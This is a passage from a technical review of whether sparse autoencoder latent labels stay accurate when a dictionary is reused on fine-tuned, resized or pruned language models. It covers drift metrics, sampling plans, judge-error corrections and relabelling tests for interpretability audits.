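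The average correlation was 0.958 for Mistral, where most latents scored between 0.9 and 1. It was 0.39 for Gemma, where about one latent in ten scored above 0.8. Gemma's FVU also rose above 11, so the usual reconstruction check would have revealed the problem. Most of the sampled Mistral latents had barely changed, even though Mistral's FVU rose from 0.32 to 0.42, which looks like a substantial loss.

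This correlation is much better evidence about labels than any reconstruction score. The drifted latent in the threat example fires on 100 of 1,000 passages in both models, and at most 17 of those passages can be the same. If it always fires with equal strength, its correlation is at most

$$r = \frac{0.017 - 0.1^2}{0.1 \times 0.9} \approx 0.08$$

L0 and mean activation both miss this latent, but the correlation would expose it immediately.

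The average also limits how many such latents there can be. A mean of 0.958 leaves an average shortfall of 0.042 from a perfect score. If a share $q$ of the latents had correlations of 0.5 or less, they alone would contribute at least $0.5q$ to that shortfall, so

$$q \le \frac{0.042}{0.5} = 8.4\%$$

At least 90% of the sampled Mistral latents therefore kept a correlation above 0.5. This is the closest published result to an upper limit on semantic drift, but it covers only one pair of models and one layer.

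It has a blind spot for weak firings. Suppose a latent fires on $n$ tokens with strength 1 in the source model. In the target model it keeps all of these and also fires on $m$ new tokens with strength $a$. If the latent is rare, its mean is close to zero and the correlation is roughly

$$r \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (m/n)\,a^2}}$$

With twice as many new firings as old ones ($m = 2n$), each a fifth as strong ($a = 0.2$), this gives 0.96. The latent could therefore score as well as the average Mistral latent even if two-thirds of its firings were now on a different concept. Someone who reads only the strongest firings would not notice the change, and an audit that counts any firing as a detection of the original concept would be wrong for most firings.

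The choice of text also matters, because fine-tuning on maths presumably changes a model most on maths, and the researchers used general pre-training text. The rarest latents in their sample would have fired only two or three times in 256,000 tokens, too few for a stable correlation. The researchers also compared numbers without reading the passages that produced them, so they did not test any label.

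They reported a second similarity score, meant to compare each latent's direct effect on the model's output. It was 0.9996 for Mistral and 0.952 for the failed Gemma transfer. They soon added a warning that both sides of the comparison used the same decoder direction, so the score mainly measured how little fine-tuning had changed the matrix that turns activations into next-token predictions.

### Different latents firing on the same tokens

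Galichin and colleagues covered more models. They trained TopK SAEs with 65,536 latents, 100 of which fire on each token, at three layers of six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They then separated two changes that most transfer tests mix together. Moving from pre-training text to chat text, with the base model unchanged, raised FVU by about 5 percent. Moving from the base model to the chat model on the same chat text added only 2 to 3 percent. (The paper does not specify whether these are points of FVU or proportions of it.)

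More than half of the apparent degradation from transfer therefore came from the text. The Qwen2.5 models showed hardly any degradation, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pre-training data. The reused SAEs were about 9 percent worse than native SAEs, even though the native ones had trained on a quarter as many tokens.

To compare which latents fired, they ran 10 million tokens of pre-training text through each base model and its chat version. They kept only the tokens on which the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which were 13 to 17 percent of the total, depending on the layer. For each of these tokens, they divided the number of latents that fired in both models by the number that fired in at least one. This ratio, $J$, ranged from 0.1 to 0.5.

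Because exactly 100 latents fire in each model, the number they share is

$$s = 100 \times \frac{2J}{1 + J}$$

A ratio of 0.1 means that 18 of the 100 latents stayed the same, and a ratio of 0.5 means that 67 did. So between 33 and 82 of the 100 latents on these tokens were different.

The reused SAEs still reconstructed these activations fairly well. Their squared error was 30 to 70 percent of the squared distance between the base and chat activations, so they captured some of what was specific to the chat model. Good reconstruction can therefore accompany a large turnover of latents in real language models, as the geometry in the previous section allows.

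However, Galichin and colleagues reported the overlap only for the 13 to 17 percent of tokens where the two models differed most. If no latents changed on the other tokens, the turnover would be roughly 4 to 14 percent of all firings. The true figure is probably higher, since some latents will have changed on those tokens too. The ratio also counts a barely active latent as much as a dominant one, so some of the turnover may be weak latents replacing one another near the TopK cut-off.

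Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning recombines existing concepts instead of learning new ones. That conclusion holds only if the latents kept their concepts, which the overlap can't establish. They did not re-label the latents to check, although they did test what a set of latents does in the chat model for one behaviour, refusal.

### High similarity between activations, low similarity between latents

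*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* measured every token of its test texts, but on one small model. It fine-tuned the chat version of Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and applied frozen Gemma Scope 2 SAEs at layers 7, 13 and 22. The table compares the model before and after each fine-tuning at layer 22, using the SAE with 262,000 latents. Three of the tasks had 2,000 training examples and 100 test examples, while tool calling had 50 training examples and 13 test examples.

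| Fine-tuning task | Cosine of activations | Cosine of latents |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The activations look almost unchanged, but the latents have clearly changed. The size of the change in activations also doesn't predict the size of the change in latents. Refusal training changed the activations slightly less than tool calling did, but changed the latents much more. Earlier layers changed less, with a latent cosine of 0.874 at layer 7 for the first task.

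The paper's introduction gives the lowest latent cosine as 0.509, but its results table and discussion give 0.557. The introduction's figures for layers 7 and 13 also differ from the table's. The introduction's figures may come from an SAE of a different size, but it doesn't mention one. The table is the better source because it gives every training step and names the SAE.

If the same number of latents fire in both models, all with equal strength, a cosine of 0.557 means that 56 percent of them are the same. This conversion is only rough, because real latents differ in strength and a few strong ones can dominate the cosine. Still, 56 percent falls within the range that Galichin and colleagues found on their divergent tokens.

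The Gemma result is harder to reconcile with the Mistral follow-up. In both studies the activations had an average cosine of about 0.96, but in the Mistral study single latents correlated at 0.958. The studies differ in model size, layer, dictionary size and text, and any of these could matter. The Mistral study used general text and an early layer, whereas the Gemma study used the tasks it had trained on and found its largest changes at a late layer. The Mistral study also measured each latent across tokens, while the Gemma study compared all latents on one token. A dominant direction like the one Delisle and Tan describe could also keep the activation cosine high in either model while everything else changed. An auditor who knows only that the activations have a cosine of 0.96 can't tell which of the two results to expect.

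To describe what changed, the paper then finds the main directions along which fine-tuning moved the activations, adds each one to the original model's activations, and records which latents switch on or off. It uses GPT-5.4-mini to sort these disrupted latents into seven categories, such as "Code" and "Safety", based on their Neuronpedia labels. Code latents made up 40 percent of the disrupted latents at layer 22 after training on sentence relations, and 25 percent after training on mathematics. The paper takes this as evidence that fine-tuning disturbs features unrelated to the task, and suggests that fine-tuning reuses code features as general-purpose scaffolding.

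These percentages come from very few latents. The method takes the ten most disrupted latents for each direction that stands out, so 40 percent is four latents out of ten, and 25 percent is five out of twenty. The totals depend on how many directions stand out, so they don't show how common disruption is. The paper's claim that safety training mostly affects early layers is based on finding 30 disrupted latents at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, but those counts only reflect that three directions stood out at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

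Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning made the code latents respond to something other than code, in which case the inherited labels would be wrong and there would be no puzzle. Checking what activates these latents in the fine-tuned models would help decide between the two explanations. The study did not do this or report FVU, so it can't serve as an example of latents that changed meaning while reconstruction stayed good.

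### A case where the error barely moves

The clearest published example of that comes from an image model. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* fine-tuned CLIP in several ways to classify photographs and applied the same frozen TopK SAE to each resulting model. It then measured what share of the latents that fired in the original model still fired after fine-tuning.

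| Fine-tuning method | FVU | Latents preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.22 | 100% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.28 | 19% |
| Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights | 0.65 | 43% |
| Penalty on any change in the activations | 0.23 | 67% |
| Penalty on latents that were silent before | 0.25 | 78% |

FVU gave clear warning of the damage from ordinary fine-tuning. Averaging the weights also left an error that few people would accept.

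In the fourth row, however, a third of the latents were no longer the same, but FVU rose by only 0.01 and centered kernel alignment, a standard measure of similarity between whole representations, stayed at 1.00. The paper's own method, in the last row, has a slightly higher FVU than the fourth but preserves more latents, so choosing between these two models by FVU would favor the one whose latents had changed more.

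A replaced latent can still have a correct label. A model that learns to attend to the ladder on a fire engine should activate a "ladder" latent that was inactive before, and the label would be correct. In one of the paper's few examples of this kind, the original model mistook a pirate ship for a schooner, and after fine-tuning the "pirate ship" latent became stronger than the "schooner" latent. Both labels fit the picture, but the examples all come from images that only the fine-tuned model classified correctly, so they don't indicate how often labels fit in general. The SAE also takes CLIP's final summary of an image as its input, so the figures may not apply to the middle layers of a language model.

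### Moves between model sizes and to pruned models

Reuse across model sizes gives some indication of which kinds of latent are most at risk. Chen and colleagues trained affine maps between models of different sizes. This tests reuse more harshly than fine-tuning does, because the two models were trained separately. Moving an SAE from Gemma 2 2B to the 9B model raised the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) from 0.21 to 0.42.

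Chen and colleagues sorted the latents of a GPT-2 small SAE into structural and semantic groups. They used a language model to rewrite sentences with the same structure but different content, for example turning a list of fruit into a list of animals. Latents that fired on every version, such as one for the last comma in a list, counted as structural, and the rest counted as semantic. After mapping the SAE to GPT-2 medium, they multiplied each latent's activation by its direct effect on the score of the actual next token, and correlated this product between the two models.

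Structural latents transferred fairly consistently, while semantic ones tended to transfer either very well or very badly. Most labels that matter in a safety audit name content, such as threats or deception, so they would fall in the less predictable semantic group. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one pair of old models, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method of sorting latents is noisy.

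In GPT-2 small, one of Chen and colleagues' latents turned down an attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) by making it attend to the start of the text instead. After the latent was transferred to GPT-2 medium, it still did this to one head but had the opposite effect elsewhere in the model, which they call somewhat mysterious. A label describing the latent as one that turns attention off would have become incomplete.

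An experiment with classifiers came closer to testing inherited labels. The researchers picked the latents on a small Pythia model that best separated two classes of text and trained a classifier on them. They then applied the classifier to the same latents after mapping them to a larger Pythia model. Across eight datasets, it usually did much better than a classifier using random latents. Retraining it on the same latents brought it nearly level with a classifier built on the larger model's native SAE. So the latents still carried information about the intended concept, but the original classifier no longer fitted them as well. The published averages cover groups of 1 to 50 latents, so they don't show how many single latents failed.

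Pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero to reduce the compute it needs, can leave reconstruction almost unchanged. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applied the official Gemma Scope 2 SAE to Gemma 3 1B with half the model's weights removed. With a pruning method called Wanda, FVU rose only from 0.011 to 0.024, and L0 stayed near 11. Removing the smallest weights instead raised FVU to 0.077 and cut L0 from 11.4 to 4.5. That FVU would still look excellent for most SAEs, even though features fired less than half as often.

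*On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) scores whether changing a set of latents alters one attribute of the model's output while leaving others alone. In six comparisons on the model's main stream of activations, the reused SAE averaged 0.70 and a newly trained one averaged 0.67, and each scored higher in three. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to control a compressed model, but the score, like the reconstruction measures, doesn't involve the labels.

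### How many labels could be wrong

No published study has tested a set of labels on both models and counted how many were right before the transfer and wrong after it. Karne's work on Serbian text comes closest, but it applies the labels to another language within one model. Any percentage given for labels that drift between models is therefore a guess.

For the Mistral model fine-tuned on mathematics, at most 8.4 percent of the sampled latents could have fallen to a correlation of 0.5 or below on general text. The share whose strong firings moved to a new concept is therefore between zero and about 8 percent. More labels could be wrong for weak firings or for mathematical text.

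For chat models, the possible share of false labels spans a much wider range. The overlap figures from Galichin and colleagues imply that at least 4 to 14 percent of firings moved to different latents. If all of those latents were detecting their old concepts in new places, no label would be false. The highest possible share depends on which latents account for the changed firings.

Suppose a dictionary has 1,000 common latents that each fire on 1 token in 100, and 9,000 rare ones that each fire on 1 token in 10,000. On an average token, 10 common latents and 0.9 rare ones fire, so the rare latents produce only 8 percent of the firings but have 90 percent of the labels. A turnover of 8 percent could mean that every latent changed slightly and nearly all the labels are still usable, or that the rare latents changed completely and nine labels in ten are wrong. Nothing suggests that the worst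 case is typical, and the Mistral correlations are evidence against it for light fine-tuning. But the published chat-model figures don't rule it out, and they leave the most uncertainty about the rare latents.

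## Spot-checking a sample of latents

Without a published count, anyone reusing a dictionary has to estimate how many labels fail for their own pair of models. A spot-check estimates this from a sample of latents. The auditor runs the same text through both models, compares where each latent fires, picks some latents, and has a judge decide whether their inherited labels still fit.

### Run the same text through both models

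If an auditor compares web text that activates a latent in the source model with game dialogue that activates it in the target model, any difference between the two sets of passages could come from the model or the text.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed that a neuron can appear to represent different things depending on the text used to examine it. They fed sentences from four collections to the same BERT model, an early Google language model, and listed the ten sentences from each collection that activated each neuron most strongly. For neuron 221, the top Quora sentences were questions about what songs meant, the top Wikipedia sentences described dated historical events, and the top sentences from novels had characters taking things out of pockets and bags. Across the four collections, the neurons they examined showed 2.5 different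 patterns on average.

In BERT, the sentences farthest along a random direction in activation space showed a pattern about as often as the top sentences for a neuron did. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain that each dataset occupies its own region of that space, and that nearby sentences tend to be similar. The top ten sentences from one dataset will therefore have something in common along almost any direction. SAE latents usually respond to something narrower than neurons do, so they may be less prone to patterns that appear in only one dataset, but avoiding this illusion takes only one extra run on a second dataset.

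The auditor should run both the source and target models on text like that used to produce the original labels and on text from the target model's own domain. Galichin and colleagues tested reconstruction on three of these four combinations, leaving out the chat model on pre-training text. If the target model generates replies, the source model should process the same replies token by token.

Sometimes the tokens can't be identical. In their study of refusals, Galichin and colleagues read the chat model's activations at the last token of its chat formatting. Base models have no such formatting, so the team read the base model's activations at a line break instead. Some of the difference they found could therefore come from using different tokens.

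### Compare where each latent fires

For each latent, let $S$ be the set of tokens on which it fires in the source model and $T$ the set in the target model. Its firing rates are the sizes of these sets divided by the number of tokens, and its firing overlap is

$$O = \frac{|S \cap T|}{|S \cup T|}$$

For the drifted threat latent in the earlier example, the overlap is at most 17/183, or 9 percent, though its firing rate hasn't changed. The version that keeps its concept can reach 97 percent.

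If a latent fires equally often in both models, the share of its target firings that are new is $(1-O)/(1+O)$. An overlap of 0.9 means that about 5 percent are new, and an overlap of 0.5 means that a third are. The old firings need no second reading, because a label that fitted a passage in the source model still fits the same passage. So if 80 percent of the target firings are old and the label fits 90 percent of those, but it fits only 20 percent of the new ones, its accuracy in the target model is

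$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 76\%$$

Overlap is only a screening measure, because an activity shift also lowers it. In the activity-shift row of the example, the overlap is at most 50 percent, even though the label is just as accurate as before.

Checking rare latents takes a lot of text. In a Gemma 2 SAE with 131,000 latents, Paulo and colleagues found that 30 percent fired no more than 200 times in 10 million tokens. In an SAE with 16,000 latents for the same model, only about 10 percent were that rare. The auditor should report how many latents fired too rarely to judge, since leaving them out without comment would make the dictionary look safer than it is.

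### How much latents vary in an unchanged model

Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, measured how much the set of active latents changes when only the wording changes. They compared prompts such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel", looking only at the latents that fired on the noun. Adding an adjective typically switched off 20 to 60 percent of the latents that had fired on the bare noun. The loss grew with more adjectives and was often larger in deeper layers, where a single adjective switched off about half.

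In the main Gemma model studied, most of the lost latents that had been active in earlier layers were now close to their thresholds, so a small change could have turned them off. In a TopK SAE, some loss is unavoidable because each newly active latent displaces another.

On the tokens where chat training changed activations most, Galichin and colleagues found a turnover of latents that falls partly within the range above. Turnover of that size can therefore occur in an unchanged model after a change in wording, such as calling a shovel yellow, and it doesn't by itself mean that labels have become wrong. But wording can't explain the turnover in a paired run, because the text is the same and an unchanged model would give an overlap of 100 percent.

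*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a latent that fired on a text also fired on its paraphrase, which should preserve the meaning. The latents came from TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2. For latents active on at least half of inputs, the rate was 96 percent or higher. For those active on 0.5 to 5 percent of inputs, it was 65 percent in the smallest SAE and 59 percent in the largest. Allowing 128 latents to fire instead of 32 lowered the rate by about 15 percentage points on average, even though reconstruction improved. Latents nearest the TopK cut-off failed to fire on the paraphrase 94 percent of the time, compared with 0.6 percent for those farthest from it.

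Huang and colleagues left out latents that were active on less than 0.5 percent of inputs because they had too few examples. Many latents of interest in a safety audit would be in that group, so an auditor learns very little when a latent doesn't activate on a single test sentence. The auditor should try several wordings and test each on the source model too.

### Choose which latents to check

The sample should include a random draw from the dictionary and every latent whose label the auditor plans to rely on. The auditor should report results for the two groups separately, because only the random draw gives an estimate of how many labels have drifted overall. Delisle and Tan split their sample in a similar way when they tested labels, taking the 100 latents whose removal did the most damage and another 100 at random.

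The random draw should give every latent the same chance of being selected. Checking whichever latents fire on a few passages would select mostly common ones. In the earlier example of a dictionary with mostly rare latents, the common tenth of latents accounts for 92 percent of firings.

Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning mainly affected a small subset of latents, which a random sample may largely miss. The auditor can check extra latents with low overlap and then weight the two groups by their size. Suppose 5 percent of the dictionary has low overlap. If 40 of 100 sampled latents from that group have drifted, and 1 of 100 from the rest, the estimate for the whole dictionary is

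$$0.05 \times 0.40 + 0.95 \times 0.01 \approx 3\%$$

Simply pooling the 200 latents would have given 20.5 percent.

### Choose passages from weak to strong

A latent's strongest examples are the easiest to find and usually the easiest to interpret, but they show only a small part of what it does. The online post *How Many Features are Active at Once?* discusses Anthropic's ratings of how well a latent's interpretation matches the text, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). The ratings fell as activations weakened. The post considers only activations above roughly 0.3 to 0.4 on the scale shown trustworthy, and notes that few are that strong.

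Drift can stay hidden in a latent's weaker firings. The latent described earlier gained two new firings for every old one, and the new ones were a fifth as strong, so its 20 strongest examples would all fit the label. If the auditor instead sorts the firings by strength, divides them into four equal groups and takes five from each, about 13 of the 20 will be on the new concept. *DECODE* (2026), which examines why automatic labelling fails, selects its 20 examples per latent this way.

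The auditor also needs passages where the latent doesn't fire. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open labelling tools, gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" fits every passage where the latent fires, but it is too broad. The auditor can see this only from passages where "stop" appears and the latent doesn't fire.

Random passages on which the latent did not fire rarely help with a rare concept, because almost none of them contain it. Delisle and Tan therefore added harder passages, on which another latent with a similar decoder direction fired. A paired run gives an even better set, the passages on which the latent fired in the source model but not in the target model. For the drifted threat latent, these would include most of the real threats it now misses.

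If there are too few such passages, a language model can write more. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) gives a language model 15 passages on which a latent fires, asks for 10 similar ones, and counts how many make the latent fire. Some latents with clear interpretations scored poorly. In early trials, new texts were less likely to activate the latent when the writing model was also given its label, so it's safer to have the model work from examples than from the inherited label.

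### Judge both models the same way

The judge, who can be a person or a language model, sees each passage with its marked token and the inherited label, and decides whether the label fits. The judge should see passages from both models mixed together, without being told which model each came from. This works well with paired runs because any passage could have come from either model. If one model's passages were web text and the other's were game dialogue, the judge could tell which model each came from.

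People find patterns that aren't there. Bolukbasi and colleagues gave two annotators sets of ten sentences without telling them which sets came from neurons and which were random. Both annotators found a pattern in 14 percent of the random sets, and only one did in another 38 percent. Adding some wrong labels to the test will show how readily a judge accepts them.

The auditor should run the same test on the source model, since a label may already have been wrong there. Suppose the auditor checks 200 random latents and counts a label as failing if the judge rejects more than half of its passages.

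| | Fits in target | Fails in target |
|---|---|---|
| Fits in source | 160 | 9 |
| Fails in source | 6 | 25 |

Of the 34 labels that failed in the target model, 25 also failed in the source model, so only nine may have drifted. An auditor who tested only the target model might report all 34, or 17 percent of labels, as drift. Six other labels seem to have improved. Fine-tuning will seldom repair a wrong label by accident, so these six are probably noise. If all 15 changes were noise, each would be equally likely to go in either direction, and at least nine would be failures about 30 percent of the time. This sample is therefore poor evidence that any label has drifted.

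Noise on this scale is realistic. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch et al., 2026) scored labels by whether a language model could use them to tell firing passages from silent ones, then repeated the scoring with new random passages from the same text and the same model. Lasting differences between latents accounted for only 18 percent of the variation in scores for one model and 7 percent for the other. The ten best-scoring latents in one draw were hardly more likely than chance to be among the ten best in another. This noise did not show in the average scores, which for one of the models stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four kinds of text. Judging a single latent therefore takes more passages, or repeated draws, than estimating an average over many latents.

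### How many latents to check

Assume for now that the judge makes no mistakes. If a share $d$ of latents has drifted, the chance that a random sample of $n$ contains none of them is $(1-d)^n$. To have a 95 percent chance of meeting at least one, the auditor needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-d)}$$

| Share of latents that drifted | Latents to check |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

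The same formula gives an upper limit on the drift rate when the auditor finds no failures. At 95 percent confidence, the limit is about $3/n$ for a sample of $n$ latents, so if none of 300 latents fail, the drift rate is below about 1 percent. In a dictionary of 16,000 latents, a 1 percent drift rate would still mean 160 wrong labels.

Real judges make mistakes, and these matter most when drift is rare. Suppose a judge catches 80 percent of drifted labels (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 10 percent of labels that still fit (its false-alarm rate). If 5 percent of 1,000 latents have drifted, the judge flags 40 of the 50 drifted ones and 95 of the other 950. Only 40 of its 135 flags, or about 30 percent, are correct, so someone has to read the flagged latents again before calling any of them drifted.

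This judge would also raise about 30 false alarms in a sample of 300, so the sample can show no failures only after a second reading clears them. If the second reading clears every false alarm but recovers none of the cases the judge missed, the upper limit rises from 1 percent to about 1.25 percent.

### Correct the estimated rate

The share of latents that a judge flags, $a$, overstates drift here, at 13.5 percent instead of 5 percent. If the judge's sensitivity $s$ and false-alarm rate $f$ are known, a standard correction for screening tests recovers the true rate:

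$$\hat{d} = \frac{a - f}{s - f} = \frac{0.135 - 0.10}{0.80 - 0.10} = 5\%$$

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the correction in this form and notes that it requires a judge better than random guessing.

To estimate $s$ and $f$, people have to check some labels carefully by hand and compare their verdicts with the judge's. The wrong labels in this set should be near misses, such as "real threat" for a latent that responds to fictional threats. Labels borrowed at random from other latents are too easy to reject, so they would make the judge look better than it is. If the drift rate is measured per latent, the error rates must be too. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of language-model judges that monitor transaction agents, warns that mixing error rates measured at different levels gives only a rough correction.

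Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include the uncertainty from this hand-checking. In the notation used here, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{a(1-a)}{n} + (1-\hat{d})^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0} + \hat{d}^2\,\frac{s(1-s)}{m_1}\right]$$

where $m_0$ is the number of hand-checked labels that still fit and $m_1$ the number that have drifted. With $n = 1{,}000$ and 100 hand-checked labels of each kind, the estimate of 5 percent has a 95 percent interval of roughly 0 to 14 percent. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate. Checking 180 labels that fit and 20 that don't narrows the interval to about 0 to 12 percent for the same amount of work. Lee and colleagues recommend a small pilot to decide on this split.

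The corrected rate can be negative when the judge flags fewer latents than its false-alarm rate predicts. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such estimates to zero. An auditor who does the same should still report the upper end of the interval. If the judge flagged 27 of 300 latents, the corrected rate would be zero, but with the 200 hand-checked labels above, the interval would reach about 6 percent.

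Using the same judge error rates for both models can show drift where there is none. Suppose 10 percent of labels are wrong in both models, but the judge's false-alarm rate is 10 percent on the source model's passages and 15 percent on the target's, perhaps because game dialogue is harder to judge. The judge flags 21.5 percent of the target's labels. Correcting this figure with the source model's error rates gives 16.4 percent, so the share of wrong labels appears to have risen by more than six points.

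Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works on a new set of cases if the judge's errors depend only on the right answer. Fiedler (2026) found in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that this assumption can fail badly. When one judge graded biology answers from two models, the gap between its sensitivity and false-alarm rate was 0.38 for one model and only 0.09 for the other. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models made the better model look worse, with high apparent confidence. The auditor should therefore hand-check labels on passages from both models.

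### A clean sample doesn't clear a particular latent

An auditor who checks 300 random latents and finds no drift can put an upper bound on the likely share of wrong labels in the whole dictionary. This doesn't justify trusting the label of a particular latent outside the sample, especially one the auditor picked because fine-tuning had changed it.

Suppose 160 of 16,000 labels are wrong, which a sample of 300 with no errors can't rule out. If all 160 belong to the 1,000 latents whose activity changed most, 16 percent of the labels in that group are wrong. Auditors tend to look at the latents that changed most. OpenAI, for instance, chose its candidates in much this way when it investigated emergent misalignment.

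A latent that passes its check may still have drifted, and the probability depends on how likely drift was beforehand. With the judge described above, a latent with a 5 percent chance of having drifted still has a 1.2 percent chance after passing. If the initial chance was 30 percent because the latent's overlap was low, it is still about 9 percent after passing. Latents like this need more passages and a second judge before anyone relies on their labels. The result also applies only to the text and target model that the auditor tested, so latents need a new check after further fine-tuning.

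## Labelling the latents again on the target model

A spot-check can reveal that an inherited label no longer fits, but to find out what the latent responds to now, the auditor needs a new label based on the target model's activations. Scoring the old and new labels on both models helps distinguish a latent that drifted from one whose label was poor from the start.

### Writing the new label

The auditor repeats the usual labelling procedure with the target model's activations. A language model (the explainer) reads marked passages on which the latent fires and describes what they have in common. The auditor should withhold the inherited label, because the explainer might just repeat it.

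A short run leaves many latents with too few passages to label them. Van der Ben and colleagues used 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens, and about half of the latents that fired at all in their larger model fired in fewer than ten passages.

### Three ways to score a label

To score a label, a second language model (the scorer) reads the label and some passages and predicts where the latent fires. The explainer should not have seen these passages.

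In simulation, the scorer predicts how strongly the latent fires on each token, for example on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the predicted strengths $\hat{a}_t$ and the real ones $a_t$, over all tokens in all passages:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

A perfect prediction scores 1 and an uninformative one scores about 0. The scale of the predictions doesn't affect the score, so doubling every prediction leaves it unchanged.

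In detection, the scorer reads whole passages without marks and answers yes or no to whether the latent fires anywhere in each one. The usual score is balanced accuracy:

$$\mathrm{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{share of firing passages answered yes} + \text{share of silent passages answered no}\right)$$

Random guessing scores 0.5. Some papers report the area under the ROC curve, which is the same number when all the answers are yes or no.

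Fuzzing uses the same kind of score for single tokens. Each passage has marks around some tokens, and the scorer judges whether they fit the label. The latent fired on the marked tokens in some passages but not in others.

Paulo and colleagues point out that a label can score well on fuzzing but worse on detection if it names the right words but not the contexts where they matter. They also had people rate how well 81 labels fitted passages. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores.

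A high score doesn't show that a label is correct. Parkhamchuk and Payne, in *Automating interpretability with agents*, checked the automatic labels of 50 Gemma 2 latents by hand and found 19 to be faulty. Most of these were too broad or too narrow, or described the input when the latent was better described by its effect on the output. Experts then wrote careful labels for 27 latents, but these averaged 58 percent on detection, against 85 percent for the automatic ones. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the scorer was poor at applying labels with many qualifications. If an auditor compares a careful handwritten label with a new automatic one, the new label may score higher even though the latent hasn't changed.

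A scorer may also do well without using the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing tests for 500 GPT-2 latents. In 91 percent of the firing passages, the token with the strongest activation was exactly in the middle. Answering yes whenever the middle token was marked gave a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the labels. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the software, but a rule that only counted marks did nearly as well. Chen found little sign that the language models had used the middle-token shortcut, though only 16 items per scorer could have revealed it.

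Cutting the passages at random positions removes this clue. It also helps to score a label borrowed from another latent as a baseline. In Chen's test on randomly cut passages, one scorer's simulation score was 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. If an inherited label does no better than a shuffled one on the target model, the auditor learns nothing from it about when the latent fires there.

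### Four scores for each latent

Detection gives four scores for each latent, because the auditor can test both the old label and the new one on each model. All four tests use the same text, but whether the latent fires on a passage depends on the model being tested.

The table uses the 1,000 passages from the earlier threat example, and we assume the scorer applies every label correctly. We also assume that "police reports", the label that was always poor, fits 20 of the firing passages and 90 of the silent ones.

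| Pattern | Old label | New label | Old on source | Old on target | New on source | New on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label holds | threat of real violence | real threats to hurt someone | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Always poor | police reports | threat of real violence | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Drifted | threat of real violence | threats by fictional characters | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
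| Too broad | threats | threats by fictional characters | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.47 | 0.92 |

If the latent has drifted, each label scores well only on the model it came from. If the old label was always poor, the new one scores better on both models, so fine-tuning didn't cause the problem. If both labels score badly on both models, the latent may not represent a concept that a short description can capture.

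The label "threats" is more troublesome because it covers both real and fictional threats, so its score doesn't change when the latent moves from real ones to fictional ones. The auditor can detect the drift only because the new label is narrower and fails on the source model. If the explainer had written "threats" again, all four scores would have been 0.91 and the auditor would have missed the drift. Using harder silent passages shows that the label is too broad. If every silent passage contains a threat of the kind that doesn't activate the latent, the score for "threats" falls to about 0.47 on both models.

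One number summarises the four scores:

$$D = (s_{old,source} - s_{old,target}) + (s_{new,target} - s_{new,source})$$

$D$ is about 0.9 for the drifted latent, about half that when the old label is too broad, and zero for the other two patterns. It is more reliable than the drop in the old label's score because it cancels differences in difficulty between the two sets of passages. If the target model's passages are harder to judge and every label scores 0.10 lower on them, the old label's score falls from 0.94 to 0.84 without any drift. The new label's score falls by the same amount, so $D$ stays at zero.

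An activity shift hardly affects these scores. In the earlier example, the latent stopped firing on half of the real threats it used to detect, but the old label would still score 0.92 on the target model. That high score is correct because the label still describes what the latent fires on, but the auditor also needs the firing rates to see that the latent now misses 55 of the 100 real threats.

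### Why comparing the wording is not enough

The same latent in the same model can get quite different labels, so a new label that differs from the old one may not mean the latent has changed, although comparing the two would take much less work. For one Pythia latent, van der Ben and colleagues drew five sets of passages from the same collection. One set produced the label "Academic paper sections like Abstract and Introduction" and another produced "Technical questions or discussions, often from forums".

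Using a different collection of text can change the label even more. Another latent in the same study got a label about bacterial species on general text and one about computer viruses on code. An auditor who labelled the source model's latent on general text and the target model's on code might report drift even if the two models were identical.

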